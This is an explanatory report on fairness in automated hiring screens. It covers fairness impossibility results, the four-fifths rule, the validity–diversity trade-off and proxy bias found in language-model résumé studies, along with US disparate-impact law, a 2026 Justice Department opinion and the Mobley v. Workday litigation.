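Here p is the share of the group that is qualified, v is the share of people the screen passes who are qualified, and m is the share of qualified people it rejects. In the table's fourth screen, v is 0.8 and m is 0.2 for both groups. The equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A, and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 9%, for group B. The error rates differ only because p differs. The exception is a screen that never passes an unqualified person, where v is 1 and the equation gives zero for both groups.

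*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that state a probability. The first of its three conditions is that scores must be accurate within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. The second is that qualified people must have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people must too. A method can meet all three only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or if it predicts perfectly.

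The nursing example shows why. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y the average score of unqualified people. If scores are accurate probabilities, they add up to the number of qualified people in each group:

group A: 50x + 50y = 50

group B: 30x + 70y = 30

Group A's equation gives x = 1 − y. Substituting this into group B's gives 40y = 0, so y is 0 and x is 1. Every qualified person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If each group had 40 qualified people instead, the employer could meet all three conditions by giving everyone a score of 0.4, but those scores would not help it choose between applicants.

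Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of these exceptions. Even the best selection methods predict far from perfectly, so an employer whose applicant groups differ has to decide which kind of inequality to accept.

### The argument against the four-fifths rule

A critic can use the example to argue that the four-fifths rule is a poor test of fairness:

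1. A fair screen gives equally qualified people the same chance of passing, whatever their group.
2. Groups of applicants for a job can differ in the share who are qualified.
3. When they do, a screen that is fair in this sense passes the groups at different rates, and the gap widens as the screen becomes more accurate.
4. The four-fifths rule compares pass rates and takes no account of qualifications.

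The critic concludes that the rule flags some fair, accurate screens and clears some useless ones.

The link between accuracy and the gap is arithmetic. Suppose a screen passes a share t of the qualified people in each group and a share f of the unqualified people. Its pass rate is 0.5t + 0.5f for group A and 0.3t + 0.7f for group B, so the ratio reaches 0.8 only if f is at least a third of t. A screen that passes 80% of qualified people must therefore also pass at least 27% of unqualified people. The last screen in the table passes 80% of qualified people but only 20% of unqualified people, so its ratio is 0.76. Its owner could satisfy the rule by passing more unqualified people, which would make the screen less accurate.

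### Three replies

The argument assumes that the auditor knows who is qualified. In practice she knows only who met the posting's requirements, whom recruiters chose or how supervisors rated people, and any of these can be biased. Suppose 40 nurses in group B are qualified, but prejudiced supervisors rate only 30 of them as qualified. A screen that reproduces the ratings rejects the other ten. The auditor can't detect this from the error rates, because she calculates them from the same ratings. She can still see a warning sign in the impact ratio of 0.60, because it requires no judgment about who is qualified. A screen that found all 40 would have a ratio of 0.80 and satisfy the rule. Castleman and colleagues chose not to use human decisions as the standard for who is qualified, partly because recruiters can be biased too.

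An employer can also meet the standard of equal meaning while treating one group badly. Suppose a model identifies the qualified people in group A perfectly but gives everyone in group B a score of 0.30. The scores are accurate, since 30% of group B is qualified, but a cutoff of 0.5 passes all 50 qualified people in group A and nobody in group B. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a survey of the field, compares this to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighborhoods. An auditor who has only the scores and outcomes cannot detect the manipulation. A language model could produce similar scores without anyone intending it, for example if its training data included little about the colleges and employers on group B's résumés.

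Others accept that the groups differ but ask why. The hospital may advertise to group A through nursing schools and to group B through a general job board, which attracts more people without licences. Or it may require intensive-care experience after years of hiring few group B nurses into intensive care. In either case, even a perfect screen carries forward an earlier exclusion. The ratio of 0.60 then reflects a real problem, though the remedy lies in recruiting or training. But the ratio can also mislead, because an employer that advertises more widely to group B may attract more unqualified people and lower its ratio. The Uniform Guidelines therefore make an allowance for special recruiting drives.

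Defenders can also reply that the rule was only meant to start an inquiry. On this view, when the perfect screen fails the ratio, the employer proves that the screen is valid and the inquiry ends. Chouldechova, whose theorem helps the critics, left equal selection rates out of her analysis of criminal justice but thought them well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for similar hiring rates.

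This answers the critic's complaint about the perfect screen but not the one about the random screen. Under the Guidelines, an employer does not have to validate a screen without adverse impact, so it never has to check whether the random screen works. The rule also gives employers that can't afford a validity study a reason to prefer a less accurate screen. The rule is defensible as a trigger for further questions, but passing it shows little about whether a screen treats qualified people alike.

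### How much validity costs in group differences

Psychologists who study hiring call a version of this conflict the validity–diversity trade-off. If the methods that best predict performance also produce the largest score gaps between groups, an employer can reduce adverse impact only by predicting performance less accurately. The standard example is the cognitive ability test, which psychologists long considered one of the best predictors. White people score an average of 0.79 standard deviations higher on it than Black people. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a cutoff that passes half of White applicants passes 21% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.43.

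The trade-off now looks smaller than it did. Sackett and colleagues combined six methods: an ability test, a biographical questionnaire, a structured interview, and tests of conscientiousness, integrity and judgment in workplace situations. Removing the ability test lowered the combined correlation with job performance from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older estimates of validity, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under their corrected estimates. With the corrected estimates, an employer that dropped the ability test would pick the better of two random applicants 69% of the time instead of 71%.

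Berry, Lievens and colleagues similarly found, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. But raising the impact ratio to 0.80 still reduces validity somewhat.

The size of the reduction is disputed. Cucina and Hayes (2023) argue that the lower estimate for ability tests leads to several paradoxes. However, Sackett and colleagues cite a review of 113 studies from this century that puts the validity of ability tests at 0.23, below their own estimate of 0.31.

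The choice of method can matter more than the trade-off. Structured interviews predict performance better than ability tests and have a White–Black gap of only 0.23 standard deviations. That gap gives a ratio of 0.82 when the cutoff passes half of White applicants, but 0.65 when it passes a tenth, so a very selective employer would still fail the rule.

A hospital with thousands of applicants can't interview them all. The research on the trade-off does not cover language-model screens, but some résumé facts involve no real trade-off. For example, a screen that stops counting years of experience reduces adverse impact with almost no loss of validity. In the Eightfold study, the screen that best matched recruiters' choices also came closest to equal selection rates by race. An employer should therefore measure whether its own screen has a trade-off before accepting one.

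The usual calculation of the tradeoff between validity and diversity may also be incomplete. According to *On the undervaluing of diversity in the validity–diversity tradeoff consideration*, it leaves out the benefits of a diverse group, which matter most where employees depend on one another's work.

### Proxies that a name test misses

A screen can ignore names and still produce adverse impact if it responds to a proxy, a résumé detail that is more common in one group than in another. Suppose a screen rejects everyone with a two-year career gap and passes half of the remaining applicants in each group. If 30% of women and 5% of men have such a gap, 35% of women and 47.5% of men pass, a ratio of 0.74. A paired name test changes only the name, for example from Emily to Greg, and leaves the career gap on the résumé, so the result never changes and the screen gets a perfect score.

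Asking a model its opinion of career gaps does not replace testing its decisions. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tested leaned toward the view that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others, GPT-5.2 most strongly and DeepSeek V3.2 least. The models were not screening résumés, and the view is not well established, because most research on gaps concerns stigma and pay rather than performance. One study that *BiasLab* cites found that mothers returning to work after an interruption earned up to 31% less.

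Iso and colleagues found that colleges can also act as proxies, and postcodes could too where neighborhoods are segregated. If the hospital is in a mostly White suburb and the prompt tells the model to prefer short commutes, the model will favor White applicants even if it never sees their names.

Languages and hobbies can also reveal an applicant's ethnicity and sex. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. Models identified the intended ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. Languages revealed ethnicity, while activities and hobbies mostly revealed sex.

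Eighteen models then scored each résumé from 1 to 100. The researchers counted how often each group had a résumé with the top score for a job. Chinese men ranked highest on average and Malay women lowest, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Asking the models to explain their scores did not reliably reduce the gap. Some of the added details could matter for a job, since a robotics club may suggest technical interest. But when the researchers changed only the languages, the Chinese version still got the top score most often in all four models they tested, although no job required a particular language.

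Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found that models could identify applicants' backgrounds without language clues, but that these backgrounds barely affected their scores. They listed English as the only language on 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied the community activities and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average, and every time when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. The average score difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

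The two experiments differ in country, models, clues and what they measured. Counting top scores turns a one-point difference into a win or a loss, which matters if the employer interviews only the top few. If the employer uses a fixed cutoff, an average difference of 0.13 points would matter little except to candidates right beside it. The Sydney candidates also met every essential requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, so a gap in pass rates could hardly have appeared. Tan and colleagues used deliberately stereotyped details and describe their experiment as a test of vulnerability. It does not measure how often real applicants lose out.

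Wording can also be a proxy. When Keita and colleagues separated descriptions from names, wording coded as male raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role that they tested, an effect that a test swapping only names would miss.

To find proxies, an auditor needs to break a score gap into parts. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) built 60,800 résumés from population statistics, so that qualifications and other details vary together as they do among real people. It divided the effect of race or sex on a score into a part that runs through job-relevant qualifications and a part that runs through demographic proxies. The two parts can cancel out. If group B's stronger qualifications add three points and its proxies subtract three, the average scores are equal and the ratio may look perfect, although the screen penalizes group B for the proxies. The study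 found five patterns of discrimination that overall measures missed.

The method depends on which résumé contents the auditor counts as qualifications. The college an applicant attended is both a qualification and a clue to race, and a career gap may or may not reflect current skills. These choices therefore require the same evidence of job validity as the screen itself.

### Choosing the test that passes

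An employer can get a good ratio from an unchanged screen by choosing which months to measure. Suppose the hospital's 500 White and 300 Black applicants apply evenly over ten months, and the screen gives them a 50% and a 35% chance of passing. Over the full period, the ratio would be about 0.70. In a single month, with 50 White and 30 Black applicants, it reaches at least 0.8 about 32% of the time by chance, so there is a 98% chance that it does so in at least one of the ten months.

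Repeated testing has the same effect. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named the problem after p-hacking, which means analyzing data in many ways and reporting only the significant results. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using a method meant to equalize approval rates for men and women. They repeated this ten times, each with a new random split into training and test data. Logistic regression had an average gap in approval rates of 20 percentage points, about twice that of the other types. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who reported only that split could present the least fair model on average as the fairest.

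A gap can also change when the applicant pool changes. When Black and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on data from one part of Boston, its gap was 8.7 points there and 30.6 points in another part of the city. These were lending models, but a hospital chain that tests a screen in one city and uses it in another takes the same risk. A hospital that tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best ratio needs to cross-validate it, just as it would if it had chosen the prompt that best predicted performance. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their tests in advance and document every analysis.

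The auditor's choice of measure can also decide the result. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) uses its title to mean reporting the measures a system satisfies and hiding the rest, and gives Northpointe's defense of COMPAS as the most famous example. That seems harsh, because Chouldechova's equation shows that COMPAS could not have met both sides' standards. But the vendor of the table's fourth screen could truthfully advertise that 80% of the applicants it passes in each group are qualified, and never mention the ratio of 0.60.

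The design of a test can even cause a screen to fail it. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés and forbade ties, the models mostly picked whichever came first, and the selection-rate ratio against Anglo candidates was 0.39. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the gap disappeared. But allowing ties can also make a screen look fairer than it is. If a system must put 50 people on an interview list, an audit that allows ties is little evidence of how fairly it will choose them.

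*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) uses multiverse analysis to prevent fairness hacking. The auditor calculates the measure under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. For the hospital, the auditor would report the ratio by month and by year, for each job and for all jobs pooled, and with and without applicants whose race is unknown.

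## How much proof US federal law demands of an employer

Suppose the hospital whose screen passes 50% of White and 35% of Black applicants has never checked whether people with higher scores become better nurses. If a rejected Black nurse sues under Title VII, the hospital must show that the screen is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not define those words. The Uniform Guidelines generally require the hospital to have validated the screen. Under the Justice Department's June 2026 reading, the hospital needs only a reasonable business purpose.

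### How validation became the test

The demand for validation grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until Title VII took effect in 1965, Duke Power confined Black workers at a North Carolina plant to the labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. The company then began requiring a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for jobs in the other departments. In the 1960 census, 34% of White men and 12% of Black men in the state had finished high school. On a set of tests that included the company's two, 58% of White and 6% of Black test-takers passed.

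The lower courts found that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, holding that an employer must prove that a requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question." Duke Power could not, because employees who had never met the new requirements were still doing those jobs well.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the employer did have a study, which it commissioned shortly before trial. A psychologist designed a comparison of employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings, and plant officials carried it out without his supervision. The Court rejected the study for four reasons. Scores correlated significantly with rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others. Nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied. The study concentrated on senior jobs, but the company used the tests to fill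 entry-level ones. And the employees studied were experienced and White, while many applicants were neither. A hospital that hurriedly scores its current nurses after a complaint could make all four mistakes.

The Court relied on the EEOC's 1970 guidelines, which the more detailed Uniform Guidelines replaced in 1978. Judges have not enforced the newer rules strictly. In 1988, four justices wrote in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* that employers need not always produce a formal validation study, even for a standardized test. In 1999, the Third Circuit was stricter, holding that a cutoff on a running test for transit police had to measure the minimum qualifications for the job.

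### What Congress wrote in 1991

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an employer sued over a practice's adverse impact had only to produce some evidence of a business justification. The worker then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job related and defines that word to mean both producing evidence and persuading the court.

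Congress kept another part of *Wards Cove*, which requires the applicant to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. It made an exception that lets the applicant challenge a decision process as a whole if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That exception suits a language model that reads an entire résumé and returns one score, since even the employer usually cannot tell how much each line contributed to the score.

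### The Justice Department's argument

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, wrote its opinion of June 9, 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. The opinion starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or push private employers to do so on its behalf. An employer that could be liable for unequal results alone has a reason to adjust its decisions until the results are equal. The office argues that this pressure applies almost everywhere, because nearly every hiring practice excludes more of one group than of another.

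Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city threw out a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better on it. The office also contends that a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

Courts avoid reading a statute in a way that raises serious constitutional doubts if another reading is fairly possible. The office therefore reads Title VII as allowing disparate-impact claims only to detect probable intentional discrimination. It borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court similarly narrowed the Voting Rights Act. The office sets three limits on these claims and holds that the statute would be unconstitutional unless all three apply.

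One limit is that, for the employer's defence to succeed, the practice need only be a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. The office reads "necessity" as including what is merely convenient or helpful. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related, and would allow liability only for arbitrary ones with "no plausible job-relatedness".

The applicant must also show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, rather than some outside factor or another of the employer's practices. She must allege specific facts supporting this when she files suit and prove them later.

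Last, the applicant must identify another method that excludes fewer members of her group and serves the employer just as well, including on cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins.

The office concludes that the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It also objects that the Guidelines make the employer identify which step of its process caused a disparity, when the statute gives that task to the applicant. The Guidelines require a validity study only where there is adverse impact, but the office argues that an employer often cannot know whether there is any until it has analyzed its results by race.

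### Arguments against the opinion

The office's examples of presumptively job-related practices include aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, the two kinds of requirement the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office attributes that ruling to an obvious risk of hidden intent, because Duke Power had segregated its workforce and imposed a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The office describes the facts correctly, but the Court accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent and wrote that good intent does not excuse a practice with discriminatory effects.

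The 1991 Act makes the employer prove its defence, which is also hard to reconcile with the office's presumption in the employer's favor. The office can answer that the employer still carries the burden and merely has less to prove. But the Act's words "for the position in question" require a link to a particular job, and "a valid business purpose", such as saving recruiters' time, could have little to do with the job.

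Congress also stated that its purpose was to codify the meaning of "business necessity" and "job related" in *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. For alternative practices, it adopted the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. The office nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must match the employer's practice on cost. The same passage quotes *Watson*, which predates *Wards Cove*, but only four justices joined the quoted part of that opinion.

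Another provision of the 1991 Act lets victims of intentional discrimination recover compensatory and punitive damages, but expressly excludes practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. Congress would have had little reason to treat the two separately if disparate impact were only a way of proving intent, as the office holds.

The office's position is stronger in other respects. The statute does not mention validation or 34 items of documentation. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, and compared the business-necessity defence to a requirement that a policy serve a valid interest. A court could therefore reject the Guidelines' detailed requirements without accepting a presumption that every selection procedure is job-related.

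The central argument is that disparate-impact law pressures employers to decide on race. The office cites no data on how often employers do this, and an employer can lawfully respond to the law by validating its screen or by defending it. The city lost in *Ricci*, so the ban on disparate treatment already covered what it had done. The office treats the same case as proof that the pressure exists even where the employer would not have been liable for disparate impact. Both points can be true, and judges will have to decide how much unlawful behavior by employers a statute may encourage before that encouragement becomes unconstitutional.

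Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that New York and New Jersey recently wrote disparate-impact protections into their own law.

### Who has to follow the opinion

Federal agencies have long treated the office's opinions as binding. The opinion therefore governs both the EEOC, which sues private employers under Title VII, and the Justice Department, which sues state and local governments. It does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. A judge may find the reasoning persuasive, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because it is reasonable.

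Employers cannot safely rely on the June opinion because it comes from the Justice Department, not the EEOC. Title VII protects an employer that acts in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC, even if a court later finds that interpretation wrong. If the EEOC formally adopted the opinion, an employer might be able to claim this protection.

Federal agencies began to pull back from disparate-impact enforcement before the June 2026 opinion. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September, the Associated Press reported on an EEOC memo instructing staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal money. The department described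 the June 2026 opinion as a further step in carrying out the order.

Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the EEOC voted in October 2026 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on employers' use of criminal records. The EEOC's proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines was under White House review, according to Law360. No news outlet appears to have reported a final rule by early December, so the Guidelines have probably not been rescinded, although the agencies that wrote them now regard the validation rules as unlawful.

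Rescinding the Guidelines would have a limited effect in court. Congress never gave the EEOC power to make binding rules about what Title VII prohibits, so judges have always decided how much weight to give the Guidelines. *Griggs* and *Albemarle* would still bind lower courts. But plaintiffs would lose a detailed official standard, and employers would lose a checklist that helped them prove their case.

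An applicant can also sue without the EEOC's support. She must first file a charge with the agency, but she may go to court if it dismisses the charge. She then has to pay for statistical experts and for the long process of obtaining the employer's records, work the EEOC has sometimes done at public expense.

### An unvalidated score under each reading

The hospital's impact ratio is 0.70 and its z is 4.1, so the nurse can show a significant disparity. Under the Guidelines and *Albemarle*, the hospital then has to prove that the score is related to nursing. A study of its own hires would do this, and so would a checklist drawn from a job analysis, with evidence that the model follows it. A lenient judge might accept testimony from experienced nurses that the listed qualifications matter. But if the prompt asks only for an overall "fit" score, there are no listed qualifications for them to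 testify about, and the hospital should lose.

Under the Justice Department's reading, the nurse's claim could fail before the hospital has to justify anything. Suppose fewer Black applicants hold an intensive-care certificate. The hospital could argue that this shortage is an outside factor and that it caused the gap. On the older approach, that argument is part of the employer's defence, and the hospital has to show that the certificate matters for the job. The office's causation rule appears to require the nurse to disprove the argument instead. She could do so by comparing applicants with the same licences and experience, if the hospital's records are good enough.

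If she succeeds, the hospital explains that it had thousands of applications and used the model to find the ones that best matched the posting. That is a reasonable business purpose, but it is less clear whether the screen gets the presumption of job-relatedness. The office's examples are background checks, aptitude tests, knowledge-based tests, SAT scores, high-school graduation and blind auditions, and none of them is software that judges résumés. But the office describes selection procedures in general as presumptively job-related, and the examples are only illustrations.

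There is a good argument for treating a general-purpose model differently from a knowledge test. Anyone can read a test's questions and see a plausible connection to the work. An employer using a model knows what it asked the model to assess, but not what the score measures. In Webster's audit, misused finance jargon was enough to earn an unqualified applicant a high score on some platforms. There is little reason to presume that such a score measures fitness for the job.

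A court that adopted the opinion would probably still extend the presumption to most language-model screens, because comparing a résumé with a posting is plausibly related to any job. The nurse could rebut it by showing that this screen does not make that comparison, and might use Webster's wrong-job test or Castleman's method of removing required qualifications. The hospital could avoid the problem by running these tests itself before using the screen. Because the tests need no performance ratings, an employer has little excuse for skipping them, even under the Justice Department's reading.

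The nurse's last chance is to propose an alternative, such as a rewritten prompt. That costs almost nothing, so cost would rarely defeat her claim, as it might if she proposed replacing a written exam with interviews. She would have more trouble showing that the new prompt works as well. If nobody has measured how well the current screen predicts nursing performance, she can't prove that another prompt predicts it equally well. The question remains debatable, and under the office's rule the hospital benefits from never having done a validity study.

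The opinion does not weaken a claim based on a paired name test. If the screen passes a résumé with the name Emily and rejects the same résumé with the name Lakisha, the nurse can allege disparate treatment, and the office accepts that statistics can help prove intent. So an employer that relies on the opinion still needs to run the name test.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: the vendor as the employer's agent

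No appeals court has decided how these standards apply to software that evaluates résumés. The case that has gone furthest is against Workday, whose challenged tools include a feature that rates how well an applicant's skills match a job posting. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed it in November 2022, and he sued Workday on February 21, 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

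Title VII covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday says it is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. According to the law firm Proskauer, he returned a month later, arguing that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software. The EEOC supported him in court, citing guidance on hiring software that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

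Lin accepted the agency argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's July 12 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting applicants. He said he had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected 55 minutes later, which suggested that no person had read his application.

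The judge distinguished this from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision, and neither does an email provider that delivers rejection letters. She also worried about a gap in the law. Workday's lawyer conceded that if a vendor secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, customers who did not know would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would then be liable for it unless the vendor counted as an agent.

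A company that provides a general chatbot falls between these examples. When a recruiter pastes in résumés and asks who should get an interview, the model evaluates people, as Workday's tools allegedly do. But the provider did not design the model for hiring and may not know about this use. Lin's order does not settle how the law treats such a provider. The employer remains responsible for its decisions regardless of who supplied the software.

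Mobley also had to identify a specific practice. Workday objected that its tools vary from customer to customer, but Lin accepted "algorithmic decision-making tools to screen applicants" as the practice. She reasoned that Mobley's rejections from more than 100 jobs, across many employers and industries, suggested a common component. This inference is enough to start a lawsuit but would be weak evidence at trial, because one man's rejections give no selection rate for any group, and people often fail to get jobs that attract thousands of applicants. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

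### The separate standard for age

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has its own test. An employer can defend a practice that disproportionately excludes older workers by proving that the practice rests on a "reasonable factor other than age". The Supreme Court held in 2005 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and in 2008 that the employer must prove this defence but need not show business necessity. The Uniform Guidelines do not cover age. The Office of Legal Counsel also sets age claims aside in a footnote, reasoning that the Constitution treats age classifications less strictly than racial ones.

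| | Title VII under the Guidelines | Title VII under the 2026 opinion | Age Discrimination in Employment Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies the screen | Validation for the job | A reasonable business purpose | A reasonable factor other than age |
| Who has to prove it | The employer | The employer, with a presumption in its favor | The employer |
| Can a better alternative defeat the defence? | Yes | Yes, if it is clearly as effective and as cheap | No |

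So the hospital's unvalidated score might survive an age claim even if the courts reject the June opinion. But the hospital would have to prove that relying on the score was reasonable, which would be harder because it never checked whether the score works.

Courts disagree about whether the Act protects job applicants from disparate impact. One of its provisions forbids practices that adversely affect "employees", whereas the matching provision of Title VII also names applicants. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that applicants cannot bring these claims, and Workday asked Lin to agree. She refused on March 6, relying partly on the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants are covered (HR Dive, 2026). In July, she also refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately (*Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, Mealey's, 2026). The Ninth Circuit could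 still overturn her ruling after a final judgment, which would end the largest part of the case.

### The fight over whether applicants can sue together

On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). She found that the applicants shared one central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. She rejected Workday's argument that its software makes no recommendations, noting that one tool rates applicants' skills as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match. But her decision was preliminary and based mainly on the allegations, and Workday could ask her to break up the group once the parties had exchanged evidence.

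In November 2025, the plaintiffs also asked to add three people and claims of sex discrimination. In January 2026, a week before their motion for a class action was due, they requested six more months. In an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), Lin wrote that their lawyers' conduct raised "serious questions" about whether they could adequately represent the group. On June 22, she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, add that she held Workday directly answerable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She dismissed a new claim for Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

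The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* quotes Workday as saying that the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications. That would answer an allegation of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact, since screening on qualifications can exclude one group more than another.

On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the class action and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of these people, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Employers choose whether to switch the features on, and only 112 of the roughly 600 employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had done so. Workday adds that recruiters at each employer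 made the decisions, so a court would have to examine them job by job.

The argument about missing scores is Workday's strongest, because a screen that was switched off cannot have harmed an applicant. Workday also points out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from employers that used the features as from those that did not. This proves little, because people joined the lawsuit after employers had turned them down, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would cover the pass rates of all applicants, by age, at both kinds of employer.

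Nobody in the case seems to have those figures. According to Workday, the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, and their expert neither analyzed age nor gave an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs could try to estimate ages from graduation dates (Mobley's résumé, for example, shows that he finished college in 1995), but many older applicants leave them out. Lin has not ruled on Workday's account of the evidence.

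The judge is scheduled to hear both motions on March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If she breaks up the group, its members could still pursue their claims individually, but few could afford the experts needed. The court has not yet considered whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact or whether an employer could justify them, so it has not tested either reading of "job related".

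### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Another California lawsuit does not raise the question of proof. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, applicants allege that Eightfold, the company behind Match Score, compiled reports on them without their knowledge or consent. According to HR Dive, they also allege that it took personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked people by their "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs rely on consumer-reporting laws, which Congress and California wrote for businesses such as credit bureaus and background-check companies. These laws give people the right to see reports about themselves and dispute errors.

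The plaintiffs therefore do not need to show that any group passed at a lower rate, and a validity study would not be a defence. If the court agrees that a match score is a consumer report, an applicant could demand a correction when a screen marked her down because a parser lost her certificate. Discrimination law does not offer her that remedy.

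## Changing a screen that fails: alternatives and forbidden adjustments

If the hospital's audit confirms an impact ratio of 0.70 and nobody can show that the score predicts nursing performance, the hospital can drop the screen or look for a less discriminatory alternative. Such an alternative would serve the hospital equally well and reject fewer Black applicants. It could be another model, a new prompt, a different cutoff or an interview.

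### Who has to look

*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (EEOC) puts the burden of identifying an alternative on the applicant. She can win even against a job-related screen if she demonstrates one and the employer "refuses to adopt" it. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* how four federal appeals courts in the early 1970s instead required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. *Albemarle* moved that burden to the worker in 1975, and Congress kept it there in 1991.

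Parts of the older approach survive. In 2006 the Eighth Circuit still counted alternatives as part of the employer's defence, and under the Uniform Guidelines an employer should look for them when it validates a screen. But the Guidelines may soon be rescinded. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's agenda projected that the rescission would take effect in January 2027.

Black and colleagues want courts to make employers responsible again for searching for alternatives. They argue mainly that developers try many versions of a model anyway, so comparing the versions' pass rates by group adds little work. A rejected nurse doesn't have the prompt or the other applicants' résumés, yet under the Justice Department's 2026 reading she must prove that her alternative works just as well.

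### Why an alternative often exists

The search is feasible because many models can be about equally accurate while selecting different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Take the earlier example of 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are. Two imperfect screens might decide as follows:

| Screen | Group A passes | Group B passes | Qualified people among all passes | Impact ratio |
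|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 48 qualified, 12 unqualified | 18 qualified, 4 unqualified | 66 of 82 | 0.37 |
| Y | 41 qualified, 4 unqualified | 25 qualified, 12 unqualified | 66 of 82 | 0.82 |

Screens X and Y each make 30 mistakes in 200 decisions. Most of X's wrongful rejections are in group B, while Y's are spread almost evenly across groups.

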